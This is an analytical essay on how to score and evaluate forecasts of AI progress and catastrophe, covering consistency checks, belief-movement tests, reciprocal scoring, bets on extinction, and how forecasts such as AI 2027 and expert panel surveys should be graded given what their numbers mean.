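Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to AGI by the end of 2030 and, later in the same questionnaire, a 25% chance to AGI by the end of 2035. If AGI arrives by the first deadline, it has also arrived by the second, so the second probability shouldn't be lower than the first. If she treats her credences as fair prices for bets, a trader can sell her a ticket for 30 cents that pays \$1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and buy a similar ticket for 2035 from her for 25 cents. If AGI arrives by the first deadline, she collects a dollar and owes a dollar. If it arrives between the two deadlines, she only owes a dollar. If it arrives later or never, neither ticket pays. She loses 5 cents at best and \$1.05 at worst.

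The evaluator can compute the guaranteed loss of 5 cents today and use it as a measure of her inconsistency. But it doesn't show which of her answers is wrong, and correcting the inconsistency may barely improve her scores. If she changes both answers to 27.5%, the total of her two Brier scores is sure to improve, but the improvement could be as small as 0.001. A colleague who gives 0% to both deadlines is consistent, but if AGI arrives in 2029, his two Brier scores will add up to 2.00, the worst possible total, compared with 1.05 for her original answers.

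Consistency checks are more useful when they link a hard question to an easier one. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.38%. Astral Codex Ten quotes a follow-up survey in which the figure rose to 1% on the assumption that AGI exists by 2070. The overall risk must be at least 1% times the probability of AGI by 2070, so a person who held both views would have to give AGI by 2070 at most a 38% chance or change one of the other numbers. These are group medians from surveys months apart, so they don't prove that any individual was inconsistent. The organisers could check by asking each person all three questions at once.

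A forecaster should also give the same event the same probability however the question is worded. The graduates whose median for AI-caused extinction was 2% in one survey and 1 in 30 million in another failed this check as a group. In a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute guessed that the wording would affect experts and superforecasters less, because the experts already had considered views and the superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be large, since even a thousandfold drop would transform the risk estimates. The institute could settle this by giving both wordings to the same experts, without waiting for any outcome.

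### Revisions that are too large or too small

A coherent forecaster can't expect her credence to rise or fall on average, because that expectation would already be a reason to change it now. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use this to work out how much she should expect to change her mind in total.

They measure movement by squaring each revision and adding the squares. Let $c_0 = p$ be her first credence, $c_1, c_2, \dots$ her later ones, and $c_T$ the last, which is 1 if the milestone happened and 0 if it did not. Because the expected revision is always zero, the expected square of each revision equals the expected increase in $c^2$ at that step. Adding up the steps gives

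$$E\Big[\sum_{t}(c_{t+1}-c_t)^2\Big] = E[c_T^2]-p^2 = p-p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The second equality holds because $c_T$ is 0 or 1, so $c_T^2 = c_T$, and its expected value is $p$. A forecaster who starts at 30% should therefore expect a total movement of 0.21.

For example, suppose a benchmark milestone requires a new model. The model has a 50% chance of appearing before the deadline and, if it appears, a 60% chance of reaching the score. The forecaster starts at 30%. If no model appears, she drops to 0%, a movement (squared change) of 0.09. If one does, she rises to 60%, also a movement of 0.09, and then either rises to 100%, adding 0.16, or falls to 0%, adding 0.36. The average movement, weighted by the probability of each case, is exactly 0.21. It would be the same if the news arrived in a different order or in many small pieces.

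The evaluator can also apply the test before the milestone resolves. Over any period, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty means $c(1-c)$. A forecaster who goes from 30% to 60% and back, twice, has a movement of 0.36 and is as uncertain as when she began. A coherent person could do this if the news really reversed, but someone who does it on every question is probably overreacting.

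With a single question, an evaluator can detect too much movement only if it is extreme, and can never detect too little. Total movement can't be negative, so the chance that it exceeds twenty times its expected value is at most 5%. From a start of 30%, that limit is 4.2, and our forecaster would need 47 swings between 30% and 60% to pass it. For a start of 50%, Augenblick and Rabin tighten the simple limit of 5 to 2.69 and then to 2.07, and their simulations suggest that about 1.3 would be enough. The test becomes much more powerful when the evaluator averages over many questions, and Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only on data with a total movement of at least 3. That would take roughly 14 resolved milestones with a starting credence of 30%, or more if the same news moves all of them together.

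Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, so excess movement seems to be a lasting habit. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing the test after the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

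A forecast can move too much because the forecaster overreacts to new evidence or forgets old evidence, and too little because she underreacts or sticks to a first impression. But if she says 30% on the first day and never changes her mind, her forecast shows no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so she passes the test until the milestone resolves. The test therefore can't distinguish a forecaster who is right that nothing relevant has happened from one who has stopped following the news.

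It is also poor at catching a steady drift, as Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge. An evaluator who suspects that forecasters keep underestimating AI should average their revisions. If the probabilities for a fixed set of milestones rise year after year, the forecasters could have anticipated some of the increase. Because milestones are correlated, the evaluator should treat each year, rather than each question, as one observation.

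### Median dates are supposed to move

The rule of zero expected revision doesn't apply to a median date. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in early 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. That 37-year shift alone isn't enough to show that the forecasters were irrational.

If AGI fails to arrive and no other relevant evidence appears, a coherent forecaster's median should move later. For example, someone who spreads her probability evenly from the start of 2027 to the start of 2037 has a median at the start of 2032. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2030, she has to rule out the first three years, and her median moves to the middle of 2033. If it still hasn't arrived by the start of 2032, her original median, the new median is the middle of 2034. Her original forecast implied both revisions, so she isn't changing its terms to avoid being wrong.

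Her *average* date does follow the rule. She gives a 30% chance that AGI arrives in the first three years, on average in mid-2028, and a 70% chance that it hasn't arrived by the start of 2030, in which case her average date would be mid-2033. The weighted average of the two is the start of 2032, which was her original average date. A median doesn't have to follow the rule. Another forecaster might give 60% to 2035 and 40% to 2060, and expect to learn next year which is right. His median is 2035, and next year it will either stay there or move 25 years later. He therefore expects it to move ten years later on average, and his forecasts are still coherent.

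The Metaculus median instead moved 37 years earlier. Six years without AGI should have pushed it later, so other news, or a change in who was forecasting, must account for a shift of more than 37 years. Augenblick and Rabin show why this still doesn't prove that anyone was incoherent. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how much total movement a coherent person can expect in it. Dates aren't bounded this way, so she can expect any amount of movement in her average date if she starts out uncertain enough, because the expected movement equals the expected fall in variance. Nobody can tell whether 37 years was too much without knowing how widely the forecasters of 2020 had spread their probability.

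An evaluator can get around this by choosing a fixed deadline and tracking the probability. The 2020 forecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 50% chance. Suppose that by 2026 this had risen to 90% in a single step. Movement would be 0.16, and uncertainty would also fall by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09. So the dramatic change in the date could correspond to an unremarkable change in a probability. However, any single step that starts from 50% passes this test. "AGI by 2033" would be a more demanding question, because forecasters with a median of 2070 presumably gave it a low probability. Even then, a community forecast is not one person's credence, and its median date will fall if people who expect AGI soon join the platform, without anyone having changed their mind.

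### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that don't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median answer, and her prize shrinks with the square of her error. If she believes the other team is trying to find the truth, her best guess about their answer should be her own best guess about the truth.

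Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can win without working hard. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and receive a prize if they all agree. They could agree on 500 million after serious modelling, on 100 million after a quick search, or on zero without doing any work. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works hard, they can match her only by working hard too. The argument also assumes that everyone who works hard will expect the others to reach the same answer.

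That assumption is doubtful for AI risk. In the paper's formal model, a forecaster cares partly about the truth, with weight $a$, and partly about the prize, with weight $r$. If her own estimate is $b$ and she expects the others to average $m$, her best report is

$$\frac{a\,b + r\,m}{a+r}.$$

When she has no reason to think the others are biased, $m$ equals $b$ and she reports her own estimate. But suppose she puts a risk at 20% and expects the others to say 2%. With equal weights she reports 11%, and if the organisers triple the prize she reports 6.5%. In this model, a larger prize produces more effort but also more conformity. Karger and colleagues reply that people won't expect bias from a team with a strong record. In the 2022 tournament, though, the experts' median for AI-caused extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', so a forecaster's reciprocal score on that question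 would depend mostly on which group she had to predict.

The paper's test of accuracy used ten questions that resolved within a month, on subjects such as oil prices, the weather and Covid-19 cases. The researchers randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. Two groups competed for prizes, one based on the Brier score and the other on how well they matched a panel of superforecasters. The third entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. Each group's median error, in standard deviations relative to the lottery group's average, was as follows (lower is better):

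| Incentive | Error of the central forecast | Error over the whole distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal score | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The reciprocal group did as well as the Brier group on central forecasts and slightly worse over the whole distribution. Both groups clearly beat the lottery group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of extinction, because on questions about next month's oil price everyone can look up roughly the same data and has little reason to expect the panel to be biased.

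The second study came closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 policies against Covid-19 would save. Nobody can observe the effects of a policy that was never adopted, so the researchers checked whether the teams agreed. They did, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Some of the rankings also fit later research, which likewise found little benefit from banning only large gatherings. But both teams rated a three-week stay-at-home order highly, and several later studies found weak evidence for it.

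The forecasters also predicted total deaths without any new policy, and that question did resolve. Their median was 280,000 American deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The country reported nearly 379,000 in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. A reciprocal score can't penalise such an error if both teams make it, and it would have penalised anyone who had correctly predicted the second wave and reported that prediction.

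Agreement can also come from a shared source. When Scott Alexander tried to judge the policy rankings for *Mantic Monday 11/15*, he looked for the best published study of such policies. He then realised that the forecasters might have done the same, in which case their agreement with the study, or with each other, would prove little. Forecasters of AGI have an even more obvious anchor, because Metaculus publishes a median. Two teams that copied it would get excellent reciprocal scores without adding any information. Karger and colleagues also worry that a forecaster may ignore a fact if she thinks the other team hasn't found it. They propose large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams help more with an obscure article than with an unusual argument, which the other team may find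 and reject.

The organisers of the 2022 tournament offered bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the people who were best at this gave lower probabilities to catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on the tournament, add that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. This is a reason to doubt the believers' knowledge of what other participants thought, but only a weak reason to doubt their knowledge of AI. People often assume that others think as they do, and this leads to larger errors for someone with unusual views than for someone near the middle. If most participants underestimated the risk, the few who got it right could still have been the worst at predicting the rest.

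*Mantic Monday 11/15* also describes a way to use later forecasters in place of present ones. For a question about 2100, traders in 2095 would bet on the outcome, traders in 2090 would bet on the 2095 market's price, and so on back to today. Each trader would wait only five years to be paid, and later traders would have more evidence. Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that every market in the chain adds work for the organisers. Somebody must also be alive to settle the final market, so the chain can reward forecasts of AGI sooner but not forecasts of extinction.

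### Bets on the end of the world

An ordinary score fails for extinction because the forecaster is scored only if extinction doesn't happen. Suppose her credence in extinction is $p$ and she reports $q$. If people survive, her Brier penalty is $q^2$. If they don't, nobody is left to apply the penalty of $(1-q)^2$. Her expected penalty is therefore $(1-p)q^2$, so she minimizes it by reporting $q=0$, whatever she believes. The logarithmic score has the same problem.

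Milder outcomes can distort a score as well. Sempere gives the example of asking whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. A forecaster who wants to be paid should say no, because money will be worth little to her if the answer is yes. In general, if the score matters only a fraction $w$ as much after a "yes", her best report is

$$q = \frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

With $p$ at 30% and $w$ at one tenth, she should report about 4%. Extinction is the case where $w$ is zero.

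A loan avoids this by paying the pessimist first. A sceptic lends her \$100 today, which she can spend before any catastrophe, and she repays a larger sum after an agreed date if people are still alive. Suppose both would consider 5% annual interest fair on a ten-year loan if survival were certain, so that she would repay \$162.89. If the probability of catastrophe is $p$, the pessimist breaks even with a repayment of $162.89/(1-p)$ dollars.

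| Her probability of catastrophe within ten years | Most she should agree to repay | Equivalent yearly interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | \$163.05 | 5.01% |
| 1% | \$164.53 | 5.1% |
| 10% | \$180.99 | 6.1% |
| 50% | \$325.78 | 12.5% |

A sceptic who believes 0.1% and a pessimist who believes 10% could agree on any repayment between \$163.05 and \$180.99, and both would expect to gain. But that range spans only about one percentage point of interest a year. The price could easily move by more than that if the pessimist needed cash or the sceptic doubted that the pessimist would repay. It would therefore not show the difference between 0.1% and 1%, which matters a great deal for policy.

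Another problem is that an ordinary bank loan also goes unpaid after extinction, so if a bank will lend to the pessimist at 5%, she has no financial reason to pay the sceptic 6%. She might still take his loan as a public commitment, which would show that she is willing to stake some money and her reputation, but would put only a rough lower bound on her credence. The loan is also a real bet only if she spends the \$100 before the catastrophe, because she gains nothing from the catastrophe if she has saved the money.

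People have made few large bets of this kind, perhaps for these reasons. Sempere notes that Yudkowsky's published conversations with his critics in late 2021 "didn't result in a string of \$100k bets". He is disappointed that some people hold views about AI that no evidence will count against before the catastrophe, but have no short-term views strong enough to bet on. The olympiad bet was an exception, though it was for credit, not cash.

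The organisers of the 2022 tournament mostly avoided the problem. According to Astral Codex Ten, they paid participants for persuasive arguments, for predicting one another, and for forecasting smaller events on the way to a catastrophe, such as a limited nuclear exchange. For extinction itself, they largely had to trust people to say what they thought. Even a payment in 2100 would have rewarded accuracy very little, because survival until then is only 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction as under the experts' 3%.

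### Replaying a game from a saved position

Alexander reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test AI forecasters. They can save a position, play on from it as often as they like, and compare a forecast with how often the event happened across those games. Alexander gives no results yet.

Suppose researchers play a position 1,000 times and one side conquers its neighbour by a certain turn in 320 of the games. The frequency is 32%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. One forecaster had said 30% and another 40%. Their squared distances from the frequency are 0.0004 and 0.0064, so the first was clearly better. If the researchers had played the game only once, the second forecaster would still have had the better Brier score almost a third of the time, whenever the conquest happened. In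 the real world, it would take about 650 independent questions like this one to give the first forecaster a 95% chance of a better average Brier score.

Replays could also show whether forecasters understand causes. Suppose someone asks how likely an AI disaster is if the US government starts to license large training runs. The probability may be higher than without licences because governments are more likely to act when AI already looks dangerous, but a reader could wrongly conclude that licences cause disasters. Karger and colleagues make the same point about mask mandates, which are most likely where a pandemic is worst. In Freeciv, researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and play both versions many times. The difference in how often an outcome occurs in the two versions is the effect of the decision.

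AI systems that do well on ordinary questions may do badly on conditional ones. Alexander says that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Some companies already offer AI forecasts on conditional questions. One approach is to have an AI make a forecast for every combination of the relevant circumstances, but ten yes/no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, and Alexander knows of no study of how well this works.

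He concedes that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but he hopes the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts will be similar in both. This is a weaker assumption than that skill itself carries over. Researchers can partly test it, since ordinary and conditional questions about the real world do resolve, but they can't test the causal part in the same way. Freeciv could also help show whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones, which the 2022 tournament has so far left open. A game covers centuries in hours, so researchers could compare forecasts for the next ten turns with forecasts for the next two hundred.

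The frequencies themselves don't carry over to AI milestones. In Freeciv, a saved position, the rules and the players define exactly which games to count, so there is no reference class problem. Nobody can rerun the world from October 2026, and even if someone could, people would disagree about what to hold fixed. Freeciv also has a fixed list of technologies, which a forecaster can learn by reading the rules or playing often, but a forecaster of AGI has to allow for discoveries nobody has listed. An AI system might become perfectly calibrated on Freeciv by learning its rules, and that record would give little support to its forecast of the first AGI.

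## How a forecaster's stated meaning limits the scores they accept

Evaluators can't choose a score until they know whether a published number is a probability, a median date or something else. Readers of several well-known AI forecasts misunderstood what the numbers meant, so the forecasters could fairly object to their scores. But a forecaster can also excuse almost any result by explaining what a number meant, especially if the explanation comes late.

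### The most likely year

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed story in which AI companies automate coding and then AI research, and build superintelligence before the end of 2027. Seven months later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI "ain't actually coming in 2027" and that even Kokotajlo now thought it unlikely this decade. Marcus treated 2027 as a date the authors had predicted and then withdrawn.

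Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which appeared with the story, describes 2027 as the modal prediction and says the authors' medians were later. It adds that readers could think of the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile for speed. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published later by AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, defines the modal year as the one in which a forecaster thinks a milestone is most likely to arrive.

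One person's credences can fit all of these descriptions. In the invented example below, no single year after 2030 has a credence above 10%.

| Year of arrival | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credence | 4% | 16% | 15% | 13% | 10% | 42% |

A forecaster thinks 2027 is the most likely year for a milestone, puts the median in early 2030, and gives an 80% chance that the milestone comes after 2027. If she loses one point for naming the wrong year, she should name 2027, though she expects to be wrong 84% of the time. If she loses a point for every year of error, she should name early 2030. Someone who publishes their most likely year can therefore accept the first penalty but has good reason to reject the second.

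If 2027 passes without the milestone, the result will favour a sceptic who gave that year 1% over the forecaster, who gave it 16%, by only 0.99 to 0.84, or about 1.2 to one. An arrival in 2027 would favour the forecaster by 16 to one. A change of date in either direction is a new forecast, not an outcome. Kokotajlo moved his dates later in 2025, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

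Marcus had also written that there was only a "very small probability" of events going exactly as the story describes. The authors would agree. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the story's AIs develop, and says any specific guess about them will be unlikely. If a story has ten details, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 0.1% chance. A score for the whole story would mostly penalise its authors for including details. An evaluator can score a separate claim, such as "superintelligence by the end of 2027", once the authors give a probability for it.

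### Grading by pace

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades the group's own story by how fast reality was following it. Each measurable prediction gets a pace, which is 1 if progress matched the story and 0.5 if it was half as fast. For example, the story had allowed about two months after publication for a valuation of \$500 billion, but it took about six, which is a pace of one third by the simplest calculation.

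| Quantity | In the story | In reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best SWE-Bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | \$18 billion | about \$20 billion |
| Leading company worth \$500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's head start | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall pace was roughly 65%, but this depends on how the predictions are weighted. The 15 individual predictions had a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of them concerned computing power, so the project averaged within categories first, which gave 58–66%. This is sensible, because the authors are mostly unsure what a given amount of computing power will achieve and don't want forecasts of computing power to dominate the grade.

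No probability enters this calculation. The authors could have given their timetable a 1% chance or a 90% chance, and its pace would have been the same. Pace measures the distance from a single path, and anyone who treats it as a penalty rewards one particular way of choosing that path. Suppose the story allows a time $t$ for a milestone and reality takes $T$, so that the pace is $t/T$. If half as fast is as bad as twice as fast, a natural penalty is

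$$|\ln(t/T)| = |\ln t - \ln T|,$$

and the forecaster minimises its expected value by setting $t$ to her median for $T$. Authors who publish a mode that comes before their median should expect a pace below 1.

The invented forecaster shows how far below. If her story starts in April 2025 and reaches the milestone in mid-2027, it allows two and a quarter years. Her median allows almost five, so she thinks a pace below about 45% is as likely as one above it. For her, a grade of 65% would mean that progress had been faster than she expected. Something similar was true of Kokotajlo. After an adjustment for slower growth in computing power and staff, the 65% pace implied that the takeoff to superintelligence would begin in mid-2028, and his median for full coding automation was then 2029. (The takeoff itself would take longer than he expected.)

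The project describes its method as writing down a trajectory, waiting, checking how closely the pace of events matches it, and then moving the later dates accordingly. That seems a reasonable way to make the next forecast, but it is less useful for judging the probabilities in the last one.

By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%. Todd cites this figure when he calls AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts. He also notes that it was a modal forecast and that its authors' mode is earlier than their median. In a period of rapid progress, an early mode will look more accurate than the same person's median, so the comparison favors AI 2027.

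In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes Lifland's conclusion that this acceleration is five months ahead of the story if METR is right. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on real work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is far behind the story. The length of the tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew between June and October, but much more slowly than in the story. Both claims could be true because they concern different quantities, but in that case the story has no single pace.

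A stated probability would allow a proper score. Zvi reports that Kokotajlo had given about 4% to the kind of acceleration that occurred. If Kokotajlo recorded the 4% beforehand, with a definite threshold, his logarithmic penalty is 3.2.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Many AI forecasts come with a condition. AI 2027's original forecast of superhuman coders assumed no large-scale catastrophe, no government or self-imposed slowdown, and no significant supply chain disruption. The August 2026 dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* are "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". By 10 November the AI Futures Project thought an intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all. Its forecasters expected an AI that can take over AI research to arrive that year, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

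An evaluator can score a conditional forecast if he cancels the score when the condition fails, as one might call off a bet. Let $P(A)$ be the forecaster's credence that the condition will hold, $p$ her credence in the milestone given that it holds, and $q$ her report. Her expected Brier penalty is

$$P(A)\,\big[\,p(1-p) + (q-p)^2\,\big],$$

which is lowest at $q=p$. The score is therefore proper for conditional credences, provided that everyone can tell whether the condition held.

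The training pauses of 2026 make that hard. Axios reported on 18 August, two days after the August update, that OpenAI had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported a broader pause in September. If "as fast as is technically feasible" is taken literally, the condition has already failed and nobody can score the August dates. The November wording is easier to apply, since two weeks at one company is probably not a "substantial" slowdown. But the project would need to define "substantial", for example as a halt of three months in the largest training runs at two of the leading companies.

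Without such a rule, forecasters may get credit when an AI arrives on time despite a slowdown, since it would presumably have come even sooner without one, but be excused when it arrives late. Suppose a forecaster thinks a slowdown is as likely as not, and gives a milestone a 60% chance without one and 30% with one. If the evaluator counts successes under a slowdown but cancels failures, 45% of all cases are scored "yes" and 20% "no". Her best report is then 45/65, or 69%, although she believes the chance without a slowdown is 60%.

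The condition "if nobody slowed down" is also ambiguous. It can describe what would happen if companies carried on regardless, or what to expect on learning that they did carry on. These differ because companies are more likely to slow down when AI is advancing dangerously fast. Suppose the technology is equally likely to be fast or slow. If nobody slows down, the milestone has a 90% chance of arriving on time in the fast case and a 10% chance in the slow case. Companies have an 80% chance of slowing down in the fast case and a 20% chance in the slow case. If they carried on regardless, the milestone would have a 50% chance of arriving on time. But if we learn that they did carry on, the technology is probably slow, and the chance is only 26%. When scores are cancelled if companies slow down, a forecast of 26% has the best expected score, but the AI Futures Project's wording suggests that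 it means something like the 50%. Over many such cases, its forecasts could then look too fast even if its view of the technology were right.

The project's forecasters are also campaigning for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, a slowdown that would cancel their scores. This isn't dishonest, since a warning is supposed to change what people do, but it is a reason to also publish an unconditional forecast, which can be scored whatever the companies do. If a forecaster gives the milestone 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and gives the slowdown 30%, her unconditional forecast is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%.

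### A share of votes reported as a chance

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its panel saw a "23% chance" of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had asked the experts what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress", rather than slow or moderate, as "best matching the general level of AI progress" at the end of 2030.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a share of votes is not a probability. If an election model predicts that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote, his chance of winning might be 70% or 90%. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure. At least one forecaster on the panel misread the question as asking for the chance that each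 scenario would get the most votes.

One of the report's authors, speaking personally, defended the use of probabilities, arguing that asking about the panel's later verdict lets the institute reward accuracy on a question that has no other clear answer, and that related research supports forecasts of other people's judgements. The author agreed that the report should have included the words "best matching". In early December the critic noted that the institute had gone further and now wrote that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

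Some arithmetic suggests when the defence works. Let $p$ be a respondent's credence that progress will be rapid, $a$ the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it is, and $b$ the share that would choose "rapid" if it isn't. She should expect a share of $pa+(1-p)b$ to choose "rapid".

| Panel choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Panel choosing it otherwise | Credence implied by an expected share of 23% |
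| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 70% | 10% | 22% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

The share equals the credence if the panel will be unanimous and correct. It could be several times the credence if a fifth of the panel would choose "rapid" whatever happened. This is plausible because some panelists reportedly thought AI had already reached the *slow* scenario, which the critic considered close to AGI.

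The answer also depends on how the institute scores it. The critic imagines asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that an Icelandic volcano has erupted. The true share will be close to 0% or 100%, so the critic concludes that someone with a 51% credence in an eruption should answer 100%. That is correct if the penalty is the distance from the true share, but if it is the squared distance, her best answer is 51%. Respondents who didn't know the penalty, or didn't think about it, could reasonably have answered either way.

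Squared error against the actual vote is a fair score for the 23%, but a Brier score on whether progress "was rapid" is not, even if some other authority could decide whether it was. No score on this question can distinguish a respondent who expects AI to stagnate from one who expects the slow scenario, because both would predict votes for "slow".

The institute's AGI question, by contrast, asked for a real probability: the chance that a majority of the panel would judge, before 2100, that AGI had arrived. The median answer of 80% can be given a Brier score as long as the outcome is the panel's vote. If AGI arrives and the panel fails to recognise it, a forecaster who said 80% will get a poor score that is little evidence of whether her view of AI was right.

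### Survey answers that change with the question

Survey respondents may not have a settled credence to report. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, people's answers implied earlier dates when they were asked for a year than when they were asked for a probability. The wording of the milestone mattered even more. Asterisk reports a median of 2061 for machines that can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2138 for machines that can do the same in every *occupation*. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first.

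On the betting definition, a researcher's credence is the price at which she would trade, and the survey didn't collect those prices. She might have inconsistent credences in two nearly identical events, or she might have no credence until a question prompts her to invent one. Asterisk favours the second explanation, because many of the respondents worked in areas like computer vision and may never have considered the question.

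A repeat of the survey in 2022 supports this. The organisers kept the old list of milestones, though some had already been reached. AI beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, and all three judges counted this as reaching one milestone, but the 2022 respondents gave that milestone a median date of 2027. They may have suspected a trick, but that can't explain why they placed five other milestones four to ten years away when, according to the judges, ChatGPT reached them three months later. Many respondents seem to have given a number of years that sounded right for a hard problem. Over the six years between the surveys, the median milestone's predicted date moved three years later, halfway between no change and the six-year shift expected if respondents had given the same number of years both times.

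So neither the year nor the probability is *the* credence of AI researchers. An evaluator can still score each answer against the exact question asked. If machines could do every task and every occupation in 2080, the first answer would be 19 years too early and the second 58 years too late, so there would be no single measure of how wrong the researchers were. The evaluator can also treat each wording as a forecasting method and compare their scores over dozens of narrow tasks. That would show which wording produces better forecasts, even if neither reveals what respondents believed before they were asked.

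### Numbers that their authors disown

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer put the chance of AGI within ten years at well under 0.05%. When another participant asked whether this was a subjective guess, the writer said it was and added that such guesses, "including my own", have "very little meaning or value". The writer had given a number reluctantly, feeling that nobody could join the conversation without one.

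An evaluator can still score the number. Read as exactly 0.05%, it would receive a logarithmic penalty of 7.6 if AGI arrived in time, compared with 2.3 for a forecast of 10%. That outcome would favour the 10% forecast by 200 to one. If AGI didn't arrive in time, the result would favour the writer's forecast by about 1.1 to one. The words "well under" make the penalty for an arrival larger by an unknown amount.

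Whether this is fair depends on how arbitrary the number was. If it had very little meaning, the writer should have been about as willing to say 5%. But the writer had argued repeatedly that AGI is very unlikely to come soon, and the low number reflects that view. The other participant, a paid forecaster, replied that someone who thinks technology can't be forecast five years ahead shouldn't also be very confident that AGI isn't near. This seems right, because ignorance is a reason to avoid extreme probabilities such as 0.05%.

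A forecaster with only a vague opinion can give a range instead of a single probability, and accept a range of scores. If she puts the probability of AGI between 0.01% and 20%, her logarithmic penalty is between 1.6 and 9.2 if AGI arrives, and between almost zero and 0.22 if it doesn't. Readers can then see how little she has committed to.

Todd disclaims some of his numbers more mildly. In March 2025 he listed what existing trends would imply for the end of 2026 if they continued. He now says that these "weren't formal forecasts" and counts about three as on track and three or four as too slow. He gave no intervals for them, so coverage doesn't apply, and he uses it only for the formal forecasts he made later on the institute's panel.

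### Whether "it is only my credence" is an excuse

| Forecast | Stated meaning | Scores that fit | Scores that don't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI 2027's timetable | Most likely year | Right or wrong year; Brier score, given a probability | Years of error; pace, as a grade for probabilities |
| AI Futures Project's 2026 dates | Credence if nobody deliberately slows AI | A proper score, cancelled if the condition fails | Any score that counts only successes under a slowdown |
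| Panel's 23% for rapid progress | Expected share of votes | Squared error against the vote | Brier score on whether progress was rapid |
| Panel's 80% for AGI before 2100 | Probability of a majority verdict | Brier or logarithmic score on the verdict | Either score on AGI itself |
| AI Impacts' 2061 and 2138 | Even-odds year for one wording | Error on that wording | Error on the other wording |
| "Well under 0.05%" for AGI | A guess with little meaning | A proper score for the upper bound | Calibration with forecasts the writer takes seriously |
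| Todd's trend figures | Where existing trends lead | Distance from the result | Coverage |

A forecaster who says that her number was only her credence can't then claim that a bad score doesn't apply to it. Proper scores were designed for credences, and the only assumption needed to apply one is that the number is a credence. She can still deny that a single bad score proves her unreasonable.

The forecaster has more room to object to calibration, because the evaluator has to group her forecast with others. Suppose she has given 10% to forty benchmark milestones after careful thought, and 10% to human extinction on a hunch. She can reasonably ask the evaluator to leave out the hunch. But then her record on benchmarks gives little support to her extinction forecast, and she shouldn't cite it as though it did.

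Dawid's theorem shows that a coherent forecaster who learns the outcomes as she goes expects to be calibrated in any long series that the evaluator selects fairly. She therefore can't reject a set of questions just because she would have grouped them differently. Her objection is stronger if her forecasts all resolve together in 2030, because she then learns no outcomes along the way.

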